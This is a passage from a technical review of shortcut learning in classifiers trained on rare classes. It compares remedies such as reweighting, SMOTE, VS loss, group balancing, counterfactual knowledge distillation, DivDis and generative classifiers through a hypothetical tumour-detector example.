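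| Share of all positives with the feature | One feature tested | 1,000 features tested | 28,000 features tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 80% | 63% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 36% | 0% |

With 28,000 features and only 20 positives, the test cannot detect a feature even if all 20 positives have it. That would happen by chance about once in a million times, which is too often to meet the corrected threshold of one in 2.8 million. With 100 positives, the test would detect a feature with a true share of 80% about 91% of the time.

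Cues that are rare among negatives are much easier to detect. If 1% of negatives have a watermark, the watermark passes even the strictest threshold when six of the 20 positives have it. These calculations assume independent positives, so they are too optimistic if the positives come from a few hospitals.

### Whether an informative feature is spurious

Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this definition groups together very different correlations. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, and one review reads "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" then correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal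 sense, and it is also more likely to disappear in reviews by other people.

A word can also affect the label without being informative by itself. Adding "wasn't" to a sentence can reverse the label, even if the word is equally common in positive and negative reviews. In Eisenstein's simplified model of such reviews, at least one word is informative unless negation is perfectly balanced and there are no other associations. Real text will almost never meet these conditions, so nearly every word will be an artefact by Gardner and colleagues' definition once the dataset is large enough.

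Eisenstein concludes that we can tell which correlations are a problem only from knowledge of the task. This matters even more for the tumour detector, because visible cancer cells would fail the test as clearly as the reddish tint, yet they are what the detector should use. The z-statistic is therefore useful for listing candidates, but people or further tests must then sort them.

### Finding shortcuts without group labels

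Some recent methods automate much of this work. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines a statistical test of the data with altered copies of the inputs. A language model reads unlabelled texts and proposes patterns that might serve as shortcuts, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. On one part of the data, the method tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, correcting for the number of patterns. It then repeats the test on the rest of the data, which removes most chance correlations.

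The remaining patterns are associated with a label, but the classifier may not use them. The method therefore checks whether the classifier chooses the associated label too often on texts that contain a pattern but have a different label. If it does, a language model rewrites some texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label.

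On MultiNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical stage. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on the pattern with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten. On a dataset of toxic comments, the method found patterns covering six of the eight hand-labelled demographic identities but missed "male" and "female".

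The rewriting is fairly reliable, since 94 of 100 rewritten texts checked still had the correct label. But an edit can change other properties of a text, and the method often removes several patterns at once, which overstates the effect of each. It also cannot find a shortcut that is hard to express as code, such as a writing style.

A rare class may also have too few examples for this method. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for patterns in 5,000 texts with balanced labels, so every class had more than a thousand examples. Splitting 20 positives in half would leave ten for each stage. A pattern found in half of the negatives would occur in all ten by chance about once in 1,000 times. If no other pattern stands out, that is not strong enough evidence to pass a 5% test corrected for 100 patterns.

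Zheng and colleagues' method, ShortcutProbe, searches the classifier's internal features, so it works on both images and text. It takes examples from different classes that the classifier assigned to the same class and looks for a small set of feature directions that are enough to produce that prediction. Because the examples belong to different classes, the features they share probably don't define the predicted class. The directions are unlabeled, so a developer can't tell from them whether the shortcut is, for example, a stain or a scanner.

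The method also depends on varied held-out examples. It brought little improvement when Zheng and colleagues used training images of birds instead, because the network already classified all of them correctly. If a tumour detector finds 18 of 20 held-out tumours, there are only two missed tumours to learn from, and if all 20 have the tint, those two may not reveal the shortcut.

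## Reweighting and resampling the same examples

The standard remedies for class imbalance change how much each training example counts or how often it appears. Developers give positives a larger weight, repeat them, interpolate between them or discard negatives. None of these methods adds new observations of the rare class, so each may not eliminate any of the rules that fit the positives, such as the tint rule in the tumour example.

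### Weights, copies and interpolated examples

Class weighting multiplies the loss on each positive by a constant, often the imbalance ratio. The tint rule labels all 100 tumour slides correctly, so its loss on them is close to zero and stays close to zero when multiplied by 30. Oversampling, which shows the network each positive more often, has the same effect on average. Each copied slide has the same tint as the original, so the tint rule labels it correctly too.

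Subsampling, which discards some of the negatives, can even increase the number of rules that fit. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 tumour-free slides have the tint and therefore contradict the tint rule. If developers keep only 100 tumour-free slides at random, there is a 36% chance that none of the 30 remains, in which case the tint rule fits the training data perfectly.

SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new positives. It takes a positive x₁ and a similar positive x₂, then picks a random point on the line between them:

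x_new = x₁ + λ(x₂ − x₁), with λ between 0 and 1

If x₁ and x₂ have the same tint, so does the new example SMOTE creates from them. If a weighted sum of cues gives the originals scores of s₁ and s₂, it gives the new example a score of (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂, which is above the threshold whenever both original scores are. SMOTE therefore cannot eliminate any weighted-sum rule that fits all the positives, including the texture rule, however many examples it creates. It can eliminate some more complicated rules, such as one that memorises a different accidental detail of each positive, because a mixture may show each detail only faintly.

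Interpolation can also make a chance pattern look more consistent than it is. If the pairs of positives are random and λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the synthetic examples have the same mean as the originals but only two thirds of their variance. A chance difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the classes becomes 0.49 when measured in standard deviations of the synthetic positives.

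### Why class weights lose their effect

The effect of class weights can disappear during training. For *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They tried 17 class weightings, from counting each cat 256 times as much as each dog to the reverse. The weights strongly affected the networks' answers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship to the share of photographs the networks classified as dogs.

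Networks trained with different class weights also gave the same label to individual photographs about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed. In another test, Byrd and Lipton removed some examples of one class and reduced the weight of the other to compensate, but the networks still favoured the larger class.

The logistic loss shows why this happens. If s is an example's score on the correct side of the boundary, its loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), which is close to e^(−s) once s is large. Multiplying this by a weight ω gives

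ω × e^(−s) = e^(−(s − ln ω))

Giving an example a weight of 30 has the same effect as lowering its score by ln 30, or about 3.4. When a model can separate the classes, training keeps increasing the scores, so this fixed difference becomes smaller relative to them.

Suppose only the closest positive and the closest negative determine the boundary. Their influences balance when the positive's score is 3.4 higher than the negative's. If the two scores add up to 10, the boundary lies 67% of the way from the positive to the negative. If they add up to 100, it lies 52% of the way, almost where it would be without weights. In the limit, training reaches the max-margin classifier, which depends on the examples' positions and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyzes this process formally.

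The effect of reweighting can take a long time to fade. BERT, a language model, usually needs three or four passes through the data to learn a new task, but its predictions took over 100 passes to settle under the more extreme example weights. Stopping early preserves some of the effect, as does L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights in the network and so stops the scores from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to the class ratio.

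### Losses that keep their effect

A different loss can prevent the fading. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, propose the vector-scaling loss, or VS loss:

ω × ln(1 + e^(ι − Δs))

Each class has its own values of ω, ι and Δ. The weight ω and the additive term ι only shift the score by a fixed amount, so their effect fades as the score grows. The effect of Δ grows with the score because Δ multiplies it. Kini and colleagues prove that, for a linear model and separable classes, long training approaches the rule with the smallest coefficients that scores every positive at least δ and every negative at most −1. Here δ is the negatives' Δ divided by the positives' Δ.

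With δ = 3, the boundary is three times as far from the closest positive as from the closest negative. But they also show that if the model has an adjustable intercept, this rule is the ordinary max-margin classifier with a different threshold. The direction of the boundary stays the same, so a linear tumour detector would give the tint the same weight relative to other features as before.

Deep networks also learn their features, so the loss could affect more than the threshold. Kini and colleagues tested several losses on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an imbalance ratio of 100. Accuracy on a balanced test set was 71.9% with ordinary training, 72.6% with class weights and 80.8% with the VS loss. The additive term alone also reached 80.8%. Its effect should fade in the limit, but training probably stopped well before that point. Kini and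 colleagues tuned the losses on the same images they used for the reported scores, so the gains are somewhat optimistic.

The VS loss can reduce reliance on a shortcut when it has separate settings for each group, not just each class. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 68.1% to 76.7%, compared with 70.1% for additive terms alone. But developers must know the background of every training image to choose these settings.

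*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) analyses why the group version works. It studies linear classifiers with far more features than examples, with each group's Δ set roughly equal to its share of the data. Training then drives each example's score towards 1/Δ. If 95 of 100 examples fit the shortcut and five contradict it, the targets are about 1.05 for the 95 and 20 for the five.

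In this setting, the learned weights are roughly a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and its target. The 95 examples contribute 95 × 1.05, or about 100, in favour of the spurious feature, and the five exceptions contribute 5 × 20 = 100 against it. These contributions cancel, while all 100 examples support the causal feature. With equal targets, the net contribution would be 95 − 5 = 90 for the spurious feature, compared with 100 for the causal one.

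Behnia and colleagues prove that, if the spurious signal is no stronger than the causal one, the worst-group error can then approach zero as the model grows, even when the groups are very uneven. They also prove that additive terms and weights can leave a substantial error in the same setting. However, the proof needs more features than roughly the square of the number of examples, which would mean tens of millions for 3,100 slides. They believe this condition could be relaxed. The method also needs exceptions, and in the original tumour data every tumour slide has the tint, so a larger target would have nothing to apply to.

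### Discarding examples from the larger groups

Sagawa and colleagues used a simpler method, discarding examples at random until all groups were as small as the smallest. For CelebA, this left 1,387 images in each of the four groups, or 3.4% of the training data in total. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best network trained on all the data with group weights was small and had a worst-group error of 25.6%.

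Discarding data can help because gender doesn't predict hair colour in the balanced subset, so relying on it no longer reduces how many examples the model has to memorise. More rules fit the smaller dataset than the full one, but the model is less likely to learn the shortcut.

Discarding data also reduces accuracy. The average error was 11.1%, about the same as for the small network with group weights, compared with 4.6% for the best ordinary network. In a small dataset, the loss of data could make balancing impractical. If five tumour slides lacked the tint and every other group had at least five slides, balancing would leave 20 slides in total. A weighted sum of about ten irrelevant features could then be enough to separate the tumour slides from the rest.

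Sagawa and colleagues balanced groups, which requires knowing the spurious feature. Balancing classes requires only the labels, but it leaves the association between the cue and the label intact, as the CelebA counts show:

| | All data | Classes balanced | Groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| Women without blond hair | 71,629 | about 12,550 | 1,387 |
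| Men without blond hair | 66,874 | about 11,720 | 1,387 |
| Odds of blond hair, women relative to men | 15 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Discarding people without blond hair raises the odds of blond hair by the same factor for women and men, so women's odds stay 15 times men's. Class weights have the same effect. Class balancing can still help the worst group, because blond men rise from 2% to 11% of all men in the training data, so a larger proportion of men are exceptions to the shortcut "men are not blond".

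### When class balancing helped

Experiments confirm that class balancing can help or harm the worst group. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared methods on several datasets, including CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Its spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. The worst-group accuracies were:

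| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 85.5% | 61.3% |
| Classes sampled equally often | 82.9% | 86.1% | 67.5% |
| Larger class cut down | 79.9% | 82.4% | 51.2% |
| Groups sampled equally often | 84.3% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| Larger groups cut down | 85.6% | 89.1% | 71.8% |

Sampling the classes at equal rates helped most on CivilComments, but removing examples from the larger class lowered accuracy there by ten percentage points. The differences between the methods without group labels were statistically significant only on CivilComments. Balancing groups scored higher than balancing classes on all three datasets.

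Even the methods that did not use group labels for training benefited from them indirectly. Idrissi and colleagues used labelled groups in held-out data to choose the training settings and when to stop. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 13 points on average for equal class sampling and by 24 points for removing examples from the larger class. A developer who does not know the shortcut would have to choose by average accuracy or find a substitute for the group labels.

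LaBonte and colleagues trained networks for longer, without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, class weighting and oversampling raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed until it was no better than without balancing. They believe the networks overfitted to the minority group within the minority class, such as blond men in CelebA, because training repeated or weighted those few examples so heavily.

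Subsampling the larger class worked best on CelebA, where the small group of exceptions, blond men, belongs to the smaller class and is kept in full. It did harm on Waterbirds because landbirds on water are exceptions in the larger class. There are only 184 of them, and cutting landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves about 56. The tumour detector would have the same problem if the main exceptions were tumour-free slides with the tint.

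As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues also discarded only part of the larger class, leaving it two or three times the size of the smaller one, and then sampled the classes equally often. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%). On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not beat cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller one, which reached 74.1%. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was enough to select the best method for each dataset, without group labels. But that measure would not expose the tint rule, which is perfect on both classes of held-out slides from the same hospitals.

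### Model size and pretrained features

The effect of model size depends on the balancing method. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, larger networks had higher worst-group error with group weights but lower error after group subsampling. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, using only class balancing. With a suitable balancing method, larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 percentage points when they fitted the training data perfectly and up to 40 when they did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, greater size made little difference or reduced worst-group accuracy.

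These networks had already learned features from other data, so they may recognise blond hair in men without learning it from 1,387 photographs. This could explain part of the difference from Sagawa and colleagues' results. Group balancing is not always better either, since two-layer networks in Chou and Hoang's parity task succeeded less often with balanced groups.

More recent work examines last-layer retraining, which keeps a trained network's features and refits only its last layer on held-out data. Several groups found that this improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data was balanced by class but not by group. Measurements by Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, did not support their initial suspicion that fresh data corrected a distortion in the features of the training examples.

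Hill and colleagues then varied how evenly the groups appeared in the held-out data. Retraining did no better than ordinary training when the groups were as imbalanced as in the original training data, but much better when they were more balanced. They conclude that balancing classes helps mainly because it also makes the groups more balanced. In CelebA, for example, it raises the share of images showing blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%.

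Another method they examined, automatic feature reweighting, uses the network's own errors in place of group labels. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

e^(−γp) / (number of held-out examples in its class)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example with a p of 10% counts 35 times as much as one from the same class with a p of 99%. Counterexamples to a shortcut tend to have a low p, so this also balances the groups to some extent. If the held-out data contain no tumour slides without the tint, though, the extra weight goes to slides that are difficult for other reasons.

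### Better thresholds and distorted probabilities

Reweighting and resampling can still make a classifier more useful. They counteract its tendency to predict the negative class when positives are rare. Francazi and colleagues found that balanced batches also help training start properly. In Hackstein and Bender's experiments with 100 positives and 3,000 negatives, balanced batches raised the F1 score by 6.4 points for smiles, 3.9 for gender and 1.5 for tumours. Because F1 depends on the threshold, these gains do not show that the classifiers relied on better features.

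Focal loss, another common remedy, gives less weight to examples that the classifier already labels correctly with confidence. Like class weights, it adds no counterexamples. At imbalance ratios of 10 and 30, it scored higher than balanced batches in five of six comparisons with 100 positive examples, but in only one of six with 200.

If developers only want a different threshold, they can change it after training. Suppose that a detector without class weights gives a slide a probability p of containing a tumour, and that these probabilities are accurate. Weighting positives by ω changes the probability to

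q = ωp / (ωp + 1 − p)

With ω = 30, a slide with a 10% chance of containing a tumour gets a score of 77%. The score reaches 50% when the true probability is only 3.2%. Keeping one in 30 negatives has the same effect. Training without weights and using a threshold of 3.2% would lead to the same decisions and keep the probabilities accurate, which matters if doctors use the probabilities to decide which patients need a biopsy.

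Developers can also convert the scores back:

p = q / (q + ω(1 − q))

But the formula works only if the weights have had their full effect. If long training has erased that effect, a score of 10% may already be accurate, and the formula would wrongly reduce it to 0.4%. Developers therefore need to check the probabilities on held-out data with the natural class ratio, though with only 20 held-out tumours the check will be rough.

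## Adding information about the rare class

Reweighting cannot produce a tumour slide without the tint, but other remedies add information that the labelled positives lack. This information can come from an expert, the common classes, unlabelled data, the assumptions of a different kind of classifier, or a model already trained on other data.

### Labels from a teacher

Counterfactual knowledge distillation asks an expert to label altered copies of the training images. It starts with a trained classifier and has four steps:

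1. A generator alters a training image just enough to change the classifier's answer. The result is a counterfactual.
2. A teacher gives the correct label for the altered image.
3. The altered image joins the training data with the teacher's label.
4. The classifier trains further on the original and altered images together.

If the teacher's label changes too, the alteration affected a causal feature. If it stays the same, the classifier changed its answer because of something irrelevant, which exposes a shortcut. With a pathologist as the teacher, the tumour detector could gain three kinds of slide:

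| Altered slide | Classifier's new answer | Pathologist's label |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour slide with the tint removed | No tumour | Tumour |
| Tumour-free slide with the tint added | Tumour | No tumour |
| Tumour-free slide with cancer cells added | Tumour | Tumour |

The slide in the first row is the counterexample that the cancer centre never supplied. The slide in the last row is a new positive that looks as if it came from another hospital, but it would appear only if the classifier already partly used the cells.

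The method needs no list of suspected cues, because the classifier's behaviour determines what the generator changes. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives a human teacher a web page with buttons for judging each pair of images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) repeats the procedure over several rounds, so that it can reveal a second shortcut after the first is removed.

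Hackstein and Bender applied the method to rare classes, using 1,000 altered images in each experiment. These are the F1 scores with balanced batches alone, followed by the scores after counterfactual knowledge distillation:

| Training data | Smiles | Gender | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positives, 1,000 negatives | 77.6 → 89.6 | 80.1 → 88.1 | 87.8 → 92.0 |
| 100 positives, 3,000 negatives | 81.3 → 88.4 | 82.2 → 87.0 | 86.8 → 91.5 |
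| 200 positives, 2,000 negatives | 85.0 → 88.0 | 88.4 → 92.1 | 92.7 → 93.6 |
| 200 positives, 6,000 negatives | 87.3 → 88.7 | 89.1 → 90.2 | 91.5 → 91.5 |

The average gain falls from 6.8 points with 100 positives to 1.7 points with 200, as one would expect if the method makes up for a shortage of positives. But the 1,000 altered images nearly doubled the smallest dataset and enlarged the biggest by only 16%, so dilution may explain part of the decline.

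The teacher in these experiments was a second classifier, not a person. Hackstein and Bender had trained it on ample data, so its labels passed some of its information about smiles, faces and tumours to the first classifier. The gain therefore shows the benefit of having a good teacher, which a developer with only 100 positives could not train. As a control, having the same teacher label randomly altered images would show how much the choice of alterations matters.

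The F1 scores are also indirect evidence about shortcuts. Hackstein and Bender removed the hospital cue from the tumour data for this comparison, and they did not report how the method performs on their dataset with the planted cue. Extra images could have raised the scores by reducing ordinary overfitting.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* is a more direct test, because it used small datasets with very strong known shortcuts. It compared counterfactual knowledge distillation with four other methods:

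- Group DRO, which trains on whichever group has the highest loss
- deep feature reweighting, which refits the last layer on a small set with balanced groups
- two methods that find the direction in the network's features corresponding to the spurious cue, and then either remove it or penalise sensitivity to it

Of the five methods compared, counterfactual knowledge distillation improved generalisation most consistently, and it was the only one that did not need group labels. Sidney Bender helped develop the method and co-authored the comparison, so an independent replication would be valuable.

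The generator is probably the least reliable part of this method when the class is rare. It has to produce a convincing tumour without the tint, and if it learned only from the training slides, it had no examples of one. It may also blur the cells while changing the colour, and then the pathologist cannot label the image reliably. Wrong labels do the same harm here as in ordinary training data.

### Backgrounds from the common classes

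If every photograph of a snow goose shows it on grass, photographs of other classes can supply different surroundings. In *The Majority Can Help the Minority*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) cut a rectangle out of a rare-class image and paste it onto another image, usually from a common class. The new label mixes the two images' classes in proportion to area. If the rectangle covers 40% of the picture, the label is 40% "snow goose" and 60% the class of the background image.

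The method uses a random training image as the background, so the background usually comes from a common class. It draws the pasted image with a probability that favours rare classes in inverse proportion to their size. Interpolation methods such as SMOTE mix rare examples only with each other, so they cannot show the rare class in a setting that its existing examples lack.

Park and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Balanced softmax is a loss that corrects for class frequency:

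| Training method | All classes | More than 100 images | Fewer than 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.6% | 64.0% | 5.8% |
| Ordinary, with pasting | 49.1% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| Balanced softmax | 51.0% | 60.9% | 32.1% |
| Balanced softmax, with pasting | 52.3% | 62.0% | 36.7% |

Pasting more than tripled accuracy on rare classes under ordinary training, but it added less than five points to balanced softmax, which corrects for class frequency. Much of the gain from pasting therefore overlaps with the gain from that correction.

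Park and colleagues also pasted rare-class images onto other rare-class images to check that the common-class backgrounds matter. They tested this on the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, using a loss with wider margins for rare classes. Rare-class accuracy fell from 18.0% to 8.4% with rare-class backgrounds, but rose from 18.0% to 28.8% with common-class backgrounds.

Another comparison by Park and colleagues makes it less clear that new backgrounds explain the gains on rare classes. Under ordinary training, blending two whole images transparently gave slightly higher accuracy on rare classes than pasting did (15.9% against 14.4%), although it did worse overall. Blending does not clearly put a goose in a new setting. Park and colleagues note that mixed labels also discourage overconfident predictions, which could help rare classes whether or not the network relied on backgrounds.

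Pasting relies on the spurious feature surrounding the object. The reddish tint runs through the tumour tissue itself, so a rectangle cut from a tumour slide includes the tint, and a detector could still label the new images correctly by looking for any reddish area. If developers pasted only tumours, the detector could also learn to use the rectangle's edges as a shortcut. Park and colleagues acknowledge that better performance on rare classes sometimes comes with worse performance on common ones.

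### Attention maps from the common classes

Wan and colleagues transfer information about where the object is. Their diagnosis was that a network's map for a rare class often drifts away from the object, while its map for a likely common class stays closer to it. So for each training image from a class with fewer than 100 images, their method takes the maps of the common classes that the network rates most probable and combines them into a teacher map, M_T. It then adds a penalty to the loss:

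(100 / n_y) × ‖M_y − M_T‖²

Here M_y is the map for the correct class and n_y is the number of training images in that class. A class with five images gets a factor of 20. The penalty applies only late in training, once the maps for common classes have become reliable.

The teacher map gives more weight to maps that are smooth and compact, on the assumption that shortcuts produce scattered or diffuse ones. Wan and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which training adjusts the map directly. If A₀ is the share of the evidence that lies on the background at the start, and A_T is the same share in the teacher map, the share after time t is

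A(t) = A_T + e^(−2t) × (A₀ − A_T)

The background's share of the evidence approaches the teacher's share, whether that is high or low. If the common classes' maps also highlight the water behind a speedboat, the penalty will not move the evidence onto the boat.

On ImageNet-LT, adding the method to existing techniques for long-tailed data raised accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points when networks were trained from scratch, and raised overall accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The largest gain for these rare classes was from 30.4% to 34.2%. On iNaturalist, accuracy on rare species rose by 1.3 to 2.0 points with four techniques and did not rise with a fifth.

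Whether the method improves accuracy depends on the choice of maps. With one baseline technique, the method raised overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 54.7% to 56.0%. When Wan and colleagues weighted the maps by only one criterion, accuracy was 54.0% for smoothness and 53.6% for compactness, both lower than without the method.

Resemblance between the common class and the rare one matters less. In iNaturalist, 32% of the rare-class images had teacher maps from unrelated kinds of organism, yet accuracy on those images still rose from 67.3% to 69.9%. This may be because even an unrelated class's map highlights the animal, or because the penalty reduces overfitting in general. A fixed map that was bright in the centre of every image made the results worse, so the benefit does not come from favouring the centre.

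Wan and colleagues list large, thin and disconnected objects as difficult cases, because good maps for them are neither compact nor smooth. The tumour detector has a more basic problem, because its only common class is "no tumour", and a map of the evidence for that class does not show where a tumour is. Even if a map highlighted exactly the cancer cells, the detector could be relying on their colour.

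### Rules that disagree on unlabelled data

Suppose the developers obtain 10,000 slides from new hospitals but cannot afford to label them all. If 1% show tumours, there are about 100 new positives, many without the tint. DivDis, a method from Lee and colleagues, uses such unlabelled data to find several rules that fit the labelled examples, then uses a few extra labels to choose one.

It trains one network with two or more final layers, or heads. Every head has to classify the labelled examples correctly. On the unlabelled examples, training pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence by reducing their mutual information:

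I = Σ p(a, b) × ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum is over all pairs of predictions a and b. Here p(a, b) is how often the two heads give that pair, p(a) is how often the first head predicts a, and p(b) is how often the second predicts b. If both heads predict "tumour" half the time and always agree, I is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if they always disagree, because a head that reverses another uses the same feature. It is zero only if the two heads' predictions are independent.

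In the tumour example, one head might learn to use the tint and the other the cells. The developers then have a pathologist label the slides on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that classifies more of them correctly. This uses the pathologist's time efficiently, since those slides should include the untinted tumours. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels.

DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird was on its usual background, leaving no counterexamples in the training data. Training two networks separately and choosing between them in the same way gave 36.0%, which fits the earlier evidence that networks with different seeds often learn the same shortcut. With four labels from the new data, DivDis did better than two methods that retrained on 128 labels.

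On Camelyon17, the method reached 90.4% at a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. That experiment had 455,954 labelled training images, so it provides little evidence about how the method performs when labelled data is scarce.

DivDis did poorly on the ordinary version of CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%. Just Train Twice, which trains a network and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, reached 81.1% when its own developers used group labels to choose its settings. Without group labels, its accuracy fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

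The unlabelled data must contain examples on which the shortcut and the causal rule differ, so more slides from the original hospitals would not help. The number of heads also matters. On four-picture collages like those in Teney and colleagues' experiments, two heads could not cover all four features, and even with four heads, the best accuracy on the vehicle picture was 53.4%, barely above chance.

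A rare class also weakens the pressure on the heads to differ. If both heads predict "tumour" on the same 1% of slides, their mutual information is only 0.056, even though they agree completely. The pressure is then about a twelfth as strong as with balanced classes, unless the developers increase its weight. With few positives, a head can also fit the labelled slides through chance features and give more or less random answers elsewhere. Its predictions would be independent of the tint head's, as the method requires, but the developers would have to choose between a head that uses a shortcut and one whose answers are mostly noise.

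### Modelling the whole input

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they estimate the probability of a label given an input, p(y | x). A generative classifier instead learns what the inputs of each class look like, p(x | y), and chooses the class with the largest value of

p(x | y) × p(y)

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative training changes what a classifier is rewarded for learning. A discriminative network learns little more from examples it has already fitted with a shortcut, but a generative model has to account for the entire image and so must learn more than the background.

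For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. To classify an image, they add noise to it, have the model predict that noise once for each class, and choose the class with the smallest error. They trained every network from scratch and chose settings without group labels. The first, second and last rows below give worst-group accuracy, and the "best alternative" is the best of three discriminative methods for reducing shortcuts:

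| Test | Ordinary training | Best alternative | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images, worst region in later years | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The improvement on Waterbirds and Camelyon17 was large. On CelebA, balancing the classes did almost as well. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's average accuracy was only 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training, a large loss for an eight-point gain in worst-group accuracy.

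The diffusion models had 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative networks had 26 million. Size is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds.

Li and colleagues also studied linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method that fits a bell curve to each class. For independent features, its weight on a feature is the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. In their data, the causal feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with standard deviation σ, so its weight is 2/σ². The spurious feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability ρ. Its class averages are ±(2ρ − 1) and its variance is 4ρ(1 − ρ), which gives these weights with unlimited data:

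| | Weight on causal feature | Weight on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.15, ρ = 90% | 89 | 4.4 |
| σ = 0.6, ρ = 90% | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| σ = 0.15, ρ = 99% | 89 | 49 |

The method favours features that vary little within a class. When the causal feature is very consistent, as in the first row, the method almost ignores the spurious one. In simulations it did so with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But when Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, logistic regression did better on both ordinary test data and the minority groups.

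The spurious feature is inconsistent only because of the exceptions to the shortcut. As ρ approaches 100%, the feature's variance approaches zero and its weight grows without limit. In the original tumour example, the tint is the same on every tumour slide while cancer cells vary from patient to patient, so this method would favour the tint.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (*Generative vs Discriminative?*, 2026) dispute the general claim. They argue that linear discriminant analysis has an unfair advantage on artificial data that match its assumptions. So they trained two small neural networks of nearly equal size on similar data, one discriminative and one generative. The generative network did worse in the worst group. As they added irrelevant features, its accuracy fell almost to chance, because it had to model those features too, which the discriminative network could ignore.

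In one experiment, most positive film reviews were rewritten in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. When the style matched the label in 90% of training reviews, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT, a discriminative model, and close to zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2.

Both papers used CivilComments, and their results conflict. These are worst-group accuracies for models trained from scratch, using the largest size in Kasa and colleagues' case:

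| | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 35.7% | 42.2% |
| Generative, label before the text | 61.4% | 36.7% |
| Trained to predict the text and then the label | 35.4% | 54.0% |

The last method learns to generate text, but at test time it predicts the label directly from the comment. It performed worst of the three methods for Li and colleagues but best for Kasa and colleagues.

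Thresholds may explain part of the conflict. Toxic comments are the rare class, and Li and colleagues chose their models by accuracy averaged over the two classes, which favours models that flag more comments. Kasa and colleagues used a score that the common class dominates. Their smallest generative model had a worst-group accuracy of zero, but its other scores match those of a classifier that labels every comment harmless. Imbalanced classifiers often fail this way, even without a shortcut.

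Neither paper tested a class with only 100 examples. With so few, a generative classifier would have to learn what tumour slides look like, which seems harder than learning a boundary between the classes, though it could learn much about tissue from the tumour-free slides too. Li and colleagues also say that classifying with diffusion models takes an impractical amount of computation, because each image needs many passes through the network for every class.

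### Features from pretraining

With a pretrained network, a few positives may be enough to show which of its existing features matter. Wan and colleagues' results on ImageNet-LT suggest how much this can help. For classes with fewer than 20 training examples, the existing techniques they built on correctly classified 30% to 36% of images when trained from scratch, and 69% to 73% when used with CLIP, a network pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images.

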